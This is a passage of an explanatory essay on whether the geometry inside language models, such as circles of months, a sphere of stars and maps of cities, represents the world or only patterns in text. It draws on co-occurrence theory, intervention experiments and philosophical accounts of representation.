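We check the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0 by multiplying it by each row of scores. The winter row gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, the spring row gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the summer and autumn rows give −0.8 and 0. The result is the same pattern multiplied by 0.8.

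The constant pattern gives every season the same coordinate, so it can't separate them. The two patterns with an eigenvalue of 0.8, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by √0.8, put winter at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63). These are the corners of a square, with the seasons in order around it. The remaining pattern raises winter and summer by 0.22 in a third dimension and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the square into a saddle.

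With 12 months, the patterns are the waves cos(2π*km*/12) and sin(2π*km*/12), known as Fourier modes, where *m* is the month's number and *k* is the number of cycles per year. The pair with *k* = 1 places the months on a circle. If association falls off exponentially with distance, slower waves have larger eigenvalues, so the circle dominates and the faster waves add ripples. For historical years, which don't repeat, Karkada and colleagues derive an open curve with similar ripples.

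In English Wikipedia, the association between two months does depend mainly on the interval between them, and embeddings built from that text have the predicted shapes. The activations of Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, also have these shapes, although the proof doesn't cover language models.

The theory also explains why a linear probe can recover coordinates. The probe adds waves together to approximate a straight line, and each extra wave improves the approximation. This suggests another reason why probes fail on a continent left out of their training data. A sum of waves that closely follows a straight line over one range may bend away from it outside that range, so a probe could misplace the Americas even if their vectors were in the right position relative to the others. Holding out a continent may therefore be too severe a test of whether a model has a map.

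Where text and the world differ, the geometry often follows the text or the way the model splits it into tokens. The curve for historical years in the Wikipedia embeddings has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years. Gemma 2 2B has similar activations for years that share their last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, because it processes each digit separately. In its activations for US states, the leading pattern distinguishes two-token names, such as "West Virginia", from the others. Context can correct some distortions. When Gemma receives "May" by itself, its vector for the word is out of place on the circle of months, because "may" is also a verb. If the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the distortion fades as the activations pass through the layers.

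### A circle without the month pairs

If the circle depended directly on associations between months, it should disappear without them. Karkada and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia embeddings. In their abstract, they describe the test as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but in the experiment they report, they changed the association table instead. They set the score for every pair of months to 0, as if month names occurred independently, and left the other scores unchanged. In an embedding with 1,000 dimensions and a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order.

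The missing information comes from other words. "Ski" is more closely associated with December than with August, while "beach" and "hurricane" are more closely associated with August. Suppose we set all the scores among our four seasons to 0 and add the words "snow", "blossom", "beach" and "harvest", whose scores with each other are also 0. Each new word has a score of 1 with its own season, 0.5 with the adjacent seasons and 0.2 with the opposite one. The positive eigenvalues of the new table are again 2.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. An embedding that keeps these four still has the seasons at the corners of a square, about 0.7 times the size of the original, even though their names are no longer directly associated. In Karkada and colleagues' version, ten seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

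They explain the result with a latent variable, a hidden factor that affects many words at once. Here it is the time of year, *t*. Each seasonal word *i* has a time *t*ᵢ at which it is most common, and

P(*i* | *t*) = P(*i*)[1 + g(*t* − *t*ᵢ)],

where g is highest at 0 and falls off on both sides. If words occur independently of one another at any given time of year, then over the whole year the association between two words depends only on the gap between their times. The symmetry that the original proof assumed is now a consequence of the hidden variable.

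The model also explains why the circle is so robust. The leading eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, so changing the 12² = 144 scores among the months makes little difference when the vocabulary contains many other seasonal words.

*Reconstructing Maps from Text* reports an apparently conflicting result for geography. When the researchers controlled which words occurred together, traditional co-occurrence models could reproduce a map only if city names co-occurred directly. A model that worked from stored instances didn't need direct co-occurrence. The two findings may be compatible, because the circle survives only if enough other words vary with the seasons, and the controlled text may have had too few words that vary with location.

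### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the theory to other kinds of symmetry. A symmetry group is a set of transformations that we can combine and undo, such as the shifts that move every month forward by some number of steps. If the association between two words always stays the same when we apply one of these transformations to both, the group determines which patterns can appear in the embedding, and the text determines how large each pattern is.

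One of their examples is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Shifting two chords by the same interval, or inverting both, leaves their association roughly unchanged. The theory predicts that the chords will form a circle of fifths, a standard arrangement in music theory, and the embedding contains one. A sequence of chords isn't about anything in the way that a sentence about December is, so the same mechanism can produce a circle when there is no obvious subject matter for the circle to represent.

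Another example is the night sky. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven open models unfinished sentences about what lies close to each of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. In six of the models, the activations contained a sphere from which a linear formula could recover positions in the sky, with median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees. The sphere was much weaker when the sentences were about other topics, such as a star's age or temperature. They also found no consistent relation between a star's real distance and its vector's distance from the centre. The sphere therefore matches the sky as people on Earth see and describe it, not the arrangement of the stars in space, where two stars that look close together may be hundreds of light years apart. But a star's direction from Earth is also a fact about the world, so this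 is compatible with world-involving content.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich left open whether co-occurrence could explain the sphere. Storan and colleagues argue that it can, but neither part of their evidence is conclusive. In five of the seven models, they found the wave patterns that the theory predicts for a sphere. However, they used similarities among the activations in place of word associations, so the result shows that the activations have the right symmetry but not that the symmetry came from text. They also recovered a rough sphere from four astronomy books. The average cosine similarity between its positions and the true ones was 0.55, compared with 0.22 when they shuffled the objects. They had chosen these four books out of 24 because the word associations in them correlated with true angles in the sky, which makes the result less surprising. A general sample of Wikipedia, 130 times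 as long, showed no such correlation. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems are about word embeddings and that applying them to language models rests on an empirical premise.

### Where a structure comes from and what it represents

One reading of these results is that text alone explains the geometry. The seasons' square followed from a table of scores, and any four words with the same scores would form the same square, whatever their subject. The other reading is that the time of year gives the table its pattern, so a model can recover this worldly variable from text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes the general idea that if hidden variables govern language, a good predictor must infer their state and so gain a kind of world model.

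Both readings are compatible with the same causal story, in which the time of year affects what people write and their writing affects the vectors, but that story doesn't settle what the vectors represent. Suppose a historian uses sailors' letters to draw a map of a lost harbour. All her information comes from text, but she has drawn a map of the harbour, and if divers find the quay somewhere else, the map is wrong. Now suppose a librarian shelves the same letters so that those mentioning the same landmarks are close together, and the resulting arrangement happens to resemble the harbour. The divers' discovery doesn't make the shelving wrong, because people use it to find letters, not to learn the harbour's layout.

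Predicting text doesn't by itself make a base model more like the librarian, because the tide machine also made predictions, and it did so by tracking the moon. Where the calendar and the patterns in writing about it agree, we can't tell from the geometry alone whether the model succeeds because its geometry matches the calendar or because it matches those patterns.

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports a result that seems to favour the hidden variable. The researchers generated a random walk on a hidden 4 × 4 grid, with each square producing one of four words at random. The model saw only the words, but it learned to score words from neighbouring squares differently from words from other squares. It also did this for pairs of words that had never followed each other in the prompt.

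The model may have solved the grid task without representing the grid. When Karkada and colleagues removed the associations between months, the static embedding also filled in the missing pairs, just by compressing a table of co-occurrence scores. They suggest that language models solve such grid tasks in a similar way, by computing co-occurrence statistics from the prompt.

The grid is also far simpler than anything that shapes ordinary writing. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* proposes a more realistic test, in which one language model writes ordinary-looking text while the researchers steer its activations along one of eight directions. A hidden variable they designed controls the steering, so they know exactly what a second model would have to recover.

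A model may recover a hidden variable other than the one we would name. In English Wikipedia, "ski" is associated with December, although people in New Zealand ski from about June to October. The variable that best explains such text is probably closer to the time of year as most English-speaking writers describe it than to the Earth's position in its orbit. For places in Tolkien's books, the variable is an imagined layout. For real cities, it could be people's beliefs about where the cities are, and the same difficulty arose for training on raters' opinions. People's beliefs about major cities are so accurate that we could hardly tell from co-occurrence statistics alone whether a model had recovered those beliefs or the cities' actual locations.

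Models may also make little use of the structure that researchers find in them. Berdnikov and Liokumovich point out that their models can give the coordinates of stars much more accurately than the sphere would allow. The sphere was hardest to find in gpt-oss-120b, but when they asked this model directly for coordinates, it placed over 70% of the objects within one degree of their true positions. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the probing prompts gave the models no opportunity to reason first. Still, it suggests that some of the models' success in astronomy doesn't depend on the sphere. If later processing made no use of the sphere, the sphere would not ground any content on the exploitation account, whether about the sky or about text.

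## Experiments that change a model's internal geometry

If a model's answers about astronomy don't depend on the sphere in its activations, flattening the sphere should leave those answers unchanged. Researchers can run tests like this because they can change any number inside the network. They give the model a prompt, stop at a chosen layer, change the vector for one token, and then run the remaining layers. Any difference from the original output must come from that change.

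Intervening on a model can fairly easily show that later layers depend on some state, but causal sensitivity requires them to respond to a relation between states. Williams points out that a well-known study by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) traced how particular activations affect a model's recall of facts, but didn't look at relations between activations.

Suppose we don't know whether the van compares two activations or looks up each journey in a table. Replacing the destination's activation with another town's will change the van's behaviour either way. Adding 0.05 to both activations is more informative. A journey from Ashby to Barton then involves 0.15 and 0.35 instead of 0.1 and 0.3. A comparison circuit still sends the van forward, but a table that lists only the four original values has no entry for these numbers.

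### From countries to capitals

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, asked several models for the capital of Poland, after an example that gave the capital of France. At each layer, they applied the model's output step to see which word it would produce if it stopped there. In GPT2-Medium, which has 24 layers, the leading word was "Poland" for several layers and then switched to "Warsaw" at layer 19. That layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately, caused the switch by adding a vector **o** to the current vector **x**.

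Merullo and colleagues tested whether **o** would work for other countries. They wrote prompts with no hint of capitals, such as "table mug free China" repeated several times, and replaced the feed-forward outputs in the last few layers with **o**. With "China" in the prompt, "Beijing" became the model's top prediction.

Across all countries, the correct capital rose on average from about 10th to 3rd place among the candidate words, and it came first in 21.3% of cases. In about 37% of cases, the intervention had no real effect, and sometimes it produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Similar vectors put the right word first 53.5% of the time when the task was to change a word to upper case, but only 7.8% of the time when it was to put a verb into the past tense. The effect on capitals was weaker in GPT-J, a larger model. There was no sign of the mechanism for relations that aren't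 one-to-one, such as that between a country and its official language.

Williams treats this as evidence that some relations between vectors affect later processing. He also speculates that the model might work out the offset from "France" to "Paris" and apply it to "Poland". The experiment shows that one displacement often takes a country's state to a state that favours its capital, but not that the model compares two vectors in this way. This is still more than a response to a single state, because the model moves from the first state to the second by crossing the offset between them, much as activity spreads from one place cell to the next.

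But we can't yet conclude that the offset corresponds to the relation between countries and capitals. If we ignore some intermediate steps, the model's score for a word *w* with output vector **e** is

**e** · (**x** + **o**) = **e** · **x** + **e** · **o**.

The last term is the same for every country. Suppose the state for China gives scores of 10 to "China", 6 to "Beijing" and 2 to "Warsaw", and **o** takes 5 from the names of countries and adds 3 to the names of cities. The new scores are 5, 9 and 5, so "Beijing" now scores highest. Here **o** only raises cities relative to countries, and "Beijing" scores higher than "Warsaw" because it already did before **o** was added. That initial difference could reflect which city is the capital or how often "Beijing" and "China" occur together. For Australia, the same vector might produce "Sydney" instead of the capital, "Canberra".

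### Seven days on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for structures, such as circles, that can't be split into separate one-dimensional quantities. If a point lies on the circle *x*² + *y*² = 1, knowing *x* leaves at most two possible values for *y*, so the coordinates aren't independent. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that express each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large set. After grouping directions that point in similar ways, they found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

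They then studied sums with days and months in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and concluded from interventions that both models use the circles to solve them. A circle suits these sums because counting forward corresponds to moving around it. If each day is a seventh of a turn from the next, four days after Friday is four-sevenths of a turn further on, at Tuesday. Other researchers have found small networks that learn a version of this method when trained only on such sums.

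Suppose we replace a model's state for Monday with its state for Thursday, and the answer moves forward by three days. We would expect this if the model adds days by rotating around a circle, but also if it represents the days as seven arbitrary codes and has memorised all 49 sums. Positions between the days could help distinguish these explanations, because a table of memorised sums has no entries for them. Engels and colleagues found that mentioning an earlier or later time shifts a day's state towards the previous or next day, and inferred that the circle reflects continuous time.

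Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this more directly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a smooth ring through the average vectors for the seven days, moved a day's vector around it in equal steps at layer 2, and measured the effect on later layers and on the output. The effect was small near each day and large in between, so the output changed in steps. Clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by a similar amount.

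Gupta and colleagues also used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the vector along the ring towards the next day hardly affected the hour the model predicted. Moving it the same distance off the ring, in the direction that separates late times from early ones, shifted the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore encodes the time of day almost entirely outside the ring.

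Seven separate points can still mirror the order of the days, just as the van's four activations mirror the order of the towns with nothing in between. But the finding removes one reason for thinking that later layers respond to the angles between the days instead of recognising each day individually. Gupta and colleagues also cite Feucht and others (2026), who found that a model arranged cyclic concepts in a circle but didn't use the circle to compute. Their own experiments mostly used ordinary sentences, so Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B may still rotate the circle when they do arithmetic. However, the step pattern also appeared with arithmetic prompts.

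### Counting characters

The strongest evidence that a language model uses a relation between states comes from the task of breaking text into lines of a fixed width, where a new line must start when the next word won't fit. A language model receives tokens, not individual characters, so it must work out the length of the line from the lengths of the tokens. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026).

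Gurnee and colleagues found that the states for different character counts lie along a curve in a few dimensions of activation space. As the line grows, the model adds up the token lengths and moves along the curve. Attention then twists the curve so that the model can estimate how much room is left before the edge of the line. A later step combines this estimate with others to decide whether to break the line. They confirmed this account with interventions, and also found sequences of characters that disrupt the count, which they compare to visual illusions.

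The room left on a line is the line width minus the current character count. A count of 52 on a 60-character line leaves eight characters, as does a count of 72 on an 80-character line, so a nine-letter word should go on the next line in both cases. A mechanism that estimates this difference can treat the two cases alike, as the van does when we add 0.05 to both activations. The illusions also look like misrepresentation, because the count is wrong and the error explains why the line breaks in the wrong place.

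A model that learned to predict text can apparently use a structural correspondence between its internal states and the length of a line. But even a model limited to text has direct contact with lines of text, so Bender and Koller could accept this without granting that the model has any states about coconuts.

### Squares on a board

The best-known evidence that a network's internal states can represent something other than text comes from Othello-GPT, a small network trained on transcripts of the board game. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) showed that editing these states makes the network's predictions fit an altered board, even one that no legal sequence of moves could have produced. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that a simpler edit, adding a vector that marks a square as "mine" or "yours", is enough to control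 the predicted moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a version that changes only one layer.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the results as a two-step process in which the model updates its record of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) also accepts that the encoded board has a causal role. This is good evidence that the model uses the states for the squares, but it is less clear that the model uses a structural correspondence among them.

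In Othello, a player must trap a line of the opponent's discs between a new disc and one already on the board. If I have a disc on a1, my opponent has one on b1, and c1 is empty, I can play c1. If a researcher changes the model's state for b1 from "yours" to "mine", this line no longer makes c1 legal. The effect of changing one square therefore depends on other squares, so the model combines several states.

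The three squares are also in a row, but their vectors don't have to mirror that. The model's weights could contain a rule that c1 is legal when a1 is "mine", b1 is "yours" and c1 is empty, and a similar rule for every other line, even if the vectors for the 64 squares were in no spatial order. The interventions changed the information the states carried about the squares, but not how close the vectors for neighbouring squares were to each other. Their results fit a structural account no better than they fit an account on which each state represents a square because it carries information about that square.

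Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, mention evidence that Othello-GPT relies on thousands of narrow rules. By contrast, Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that the models also learn the board's layout. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching board features without supervision. If the models do encode the layout, a structural theorist would next want to know what distorting it does to the predicted moves.

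### Moving cities towards their true positions

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested whether the geography that Gurnee and Tegmark found with probes affects a model's output. They used two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). They trained probes to read coordinates from the models' activations, then used the probes to decide how to change those activations.

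In the test on GPT-Neo's own predictions, each prompt named a city and its region and ended with "is located in the country of". Chen and colleagues took the layer 12 vector for the last token of the city's name and changed it in 80 small steps. Each step moved the probe's estimate closer to the city's true coordinates in one version of the test and further away in the other.

| Measure | Towards true coordinates | Away from true coordinates |
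|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | +0.0018 | −0.4959 |
| Change in how often the right country is in the top five | +0.0035 | −0.6984 |
| Average change in the right country's score | +0.0118 | −9.25 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model uses its spatial representations to predict words. They suggest that moving the cities to their true positions corrected only about one answer in 550 because the model was already near the limit of its ability. But pushing the cities away from those positions reduced accuracy almost to zero, so the unedited model must have been right only about half the time, which left many errors to correct. Most of those errors therefore don't seem to result from the misplacement that the probe measures.

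The large drop is also weaker evidence than it looks, because pushing the vector away from the truth has no natural stopping point. For a linear probe of one coordinate with squared-error loss, a step towards the truth changes the probe's error from *e* to *e*(1 − *c*), and a step away changes it to *e*(1 + *c*), where *c* depends on the probe and the step size. If *c* is 0.05 and a city starts 200 km from its true position, 80 steps towards the truth reduce the error to 200 × 0.95⁸⁰, or about 3 km, while 80 steps away increase it to 200 × 1.05⁸⁰, or about 9,900 km. The steps away move the vector 49 times as far, and a push that long in almost any direction might damage the model's answers.

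A push of the same length in a random direction would show how much of the damage depends on direction. Chen and colleagues report a random-noise control only for a separate test, in which they trained a classifier to predict countries from the model's last layer. The noise did not change the classifier's accuracy. When they moved Tokyo's vector towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires in the same test, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and its score for Japan fell, but its answer did not change. This small effect is more persuasive than the large drop, because the geographical hypothesis predicts which scores should rise.

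Even so, the experiment mainly concerns single states. Chen and colleagues moved one city's vector at a time, and a later layer could map that vector's region to a country name without comparing it to any other city's vector.

### Williams's reservations

Williams sees the experiment as a step towards a test of success relevance, because it makes a match with the world closer or looser and measures the effect on performance. His reservation is that Chen and colleagues scored the models by whether they named the correct country. On his view of what training selects for, the models' task was to produce probable text, since neither had been tuned with human feedback.

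Philosophers disagree about whether this matters. Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that part of a model represents a property. One is use, which she tests by changing the relevant state and seeing whether performance gets worse. She allows the task to be stipulated, so by her standard Chen and colleagues were free to choose naming countries. Williams thinks the model's history has to determine the task. In this experiment the choice probably makes little difference, because people rarely write that a city is in the wrong country.

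Williams's other, more serious reservation is that Chen and colleagues varied only the match between the model's vectors and geography. If GPT-Neo relies on a match with the statistics of place names, moving a city's vector far from its true coordinates would also disrupt that match and make the answers worse.

### Comparing capitals with word counts

Williams proposes varying how well a model's internal geometry matches the world separately from how well it matches the text, then comparing the effects. This requires cases where the world and the text differ. He suggests countries such as Australia and Nigeria, whose names probably occur more often with Sydney and Lagos than with the capitals, Canberra and Abuja.

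A researcher could choose a layer and a relation, such as the closeness between a country's vector and the vectors for its cities, and then change the vectors in two alternative ways. One change would bring the country closest to its capital. The other would bring it closer to cities whose names occur more often with its own. Both changes should move the vectors by the same amount. The researcher would score a base model by its average loss on real passages that mention the country and then one of its cities, and a tuned model by the share of questions about capitals that it answers truthfully.

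The numbers in the next table are invented. They show roughly what we should expect, for a set of countries like Australia, if the model relies on one match and not the other.

| Model and score | Match the model relies on | No change | Closer to real capitals | Closer to word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, average loss (lower is better) | Real capitals | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Base model, average loss (lower is better) | Word counts | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
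| Tuned model, true answers | Real capitals | 80% | 90% | 79% |
| Tuned model, true answers | Word counts | 80% | 80% | 65% |

For the base model, the two hypotheses make opposite predictions. For the tuned model, the change towards capitals gives the better score in both rows, even though the model in the last row is insensitive to capitals. The score is better there only because the other change makes "Sydney" a more frequent answer. Williams asks for a greater *positive* effect, which matters because comparing only the last two columns would lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion about the model in the last row.

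The two ways of scoring can also give opposite results for the same change. Suppose that 80% of writers complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" and 20% with "Sydney", and that a model gives these words probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. Its average loss is 0.59. If a change raises the probability of "Canberra" to 0.75, the loss falls to 0.51. If a stronger change raises it to 0.95, the loss rises to 0.64, because the model now gives "Sydney" a probability of only 0.05 when 20% of writers use it. The stronger change is still an improvement if the model's task is to tell the truth, even though it makes the model worse at predicting text.

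The rival structure must therefore also be limited. A structure that recorded exactly how writers continue every passage would give the lowest possible loss by definition, so no match with the world could achieve a lower loss in a base model. The comparison is fair only if the researcher chooses a compact summary of the text in advance, such as a co-occurrence table or the static embeddings used as baselines for the probes.

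### Experiments that come close

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports parts of this test on the line-breaking task. One set of added weights was trained on the task itself, and another was trained to bring the states for character counts closer to an ideal helix, a corkscrew-shaped curve. For counts from 20 to 300, the R² of the match was 0.18 in the original model, 0.19 after task training and 0.34 after helix training. But the line-breaking error was 7.3 characters after helix training, compared with 4.6 after task training.

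If success depended on closeness to the helix, we might have expected the opposite order. But the comparison is not quite fair, because task training can improve performance in ways unrelated to the curve. A better comparison would be with the original model's error. It is also possible that the model uses a match with the character counts, but that the ideal helix is a poor description of the geometry that later layers depend on.

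The train experiment by Gupta and colleagues comes close in another way, because it compares rival directions using pushes of equal length, with a random push as a control. But these directions are two places where a model might encode the time of day, whereas Williams wants to compare two things that one structure might match. The experiment also measures whether the predicted hour changes, not whether the prediction improves.

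### What could spoil the test

Changed activations may be unlike any that the model normally produces. Gupta and colleagues found that later layers react much more strongly to small changes between the days than near them, which they take as a sign that the model doesn't normally use those positions. If moving Australia closer to Canberra puts its vector in such a region, the answers may get worse even though the match has improved. Researchers can reduce this risk by making small changes, checking that real text produces similar vectors, and including random changes of the same length.

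The two structures may also be hard to vary separately. In most countries, such as France, the most-mentioned city is the capital. Suppose the pattern of closeness that fits real capitals has a correlation of 0.9 with the one that fits word counts. Moving the activations towards one pattern then moves them nine-tenths as far towards the other. Researchers can distinguish the hypotheses only by using the part of one pattern that is uncorrelated with the other, and this part has √(1 − 0.9²), or about 44%, of the full pattern's length. Choosing countries like Australia, where the two cities differ, makes this part larger, but it leaves fewer countries to test, and a model might have memorised them as exceptions.

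The results could well be mixed. The vector in the experiment by Merullo and colleagues worked for some countries and did nothing for others, perhaps because the model only weakly associated the less familiar countries with their capitals. A model might use a general country-to-capital step for well-known countries and word associations for the rest, so its states could have different contents in each case. Results may also differ between layers. Williams looks for at least one layer where the match with capitals matters more, but searching many layers makes a chance result more likely, as it does with similarity scores. Researchers should therefore choose the layer before the test or set a threshold that allows for the search.

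### Whether the evidence is already sufficient

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is already strong evidence that language models represent the world. They argue that language models meet five conditions taken from leading theories of representation: carrying information, having causal effects, supporting familiar patterns of reasoning, mirroring the structure of what is represented, and arising from a process of selection.

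Goldstein and Levinstein's main evidence for causal effects is Othello-GPT. For structure, they rely on the match between text-only models' representations and colours, and on an experiment with GPT-3 by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022). Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 small grids of 0s with a single 1, together with words for the position of the 1. After examples that involved only north and east, GPT-3 could also describe positions in the south and west, and it adapted when the whole grid was rotated. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that structure alone may not determine what a state represents, but they think structure combined with other conditions can.

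Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence for the different conditions comes from different models and different states. The interventions on Othello-GPT show that the model uses its internal states, but not that it uses a structural match, and the colour experiments find a match without showing that the model uses it. An exploited correspondence requires one relation to satisfy both conditions in the same model, so a structural theorist can't simply combine these results. This objection doesn't affect Goldstein and Levinstein's broader aim of showing that no leading theory rules out representation in language models.

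Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss contrary findings, such as the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned a fact in the form "A is B" fails when asked about it in the form "B is A". Anyone who can use a map to find a country's capital can also use it to find which country a capital belongs to. If a model can answer only in the direction in which it read the fact, that suggests it has stored an association more than a structure it can consult. They reply that such failures may show only that the model's representations are complex and sensitive to context.

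Other evidence is harder to explain by word counts. Researchers who traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku found that many of the same internal features are active for a concept in English, French and Chinese. Features like these can't depend on the statistics of particular English words. They could still depend on more abstract patterns of use that all three languages share, so they might represent those patterns rather than the world.

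Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, reaches a positive verdict with a different argument. He holds that a state R represents a feature *z* if R carries information about *z*, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to *z*, and R has a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. "Robust" means that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt the behaviour. The behaviour doesn't have to succeed. If Yetman used his map of Toronto with the compass rose reversed, he would reliably get lost, but he would still have a map.

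This would remove Williams's first reservation about Chen and colleagues, because nobody would need to decide whether GPT-Neo's task is to tell the truth or to predict text. We would still have to decide what *z* is. When GPT-Neo names a country after reading "Tokyo", its behaviour is robustly related both to the city and to the way people write about it. Yetman therefore stays neutral on whether language models represent features of the world or only features of text. Someone can accept his four conditions, agree that GPT-Neo's states represent something, and still need a comparison like Williams's to find out what they represent.
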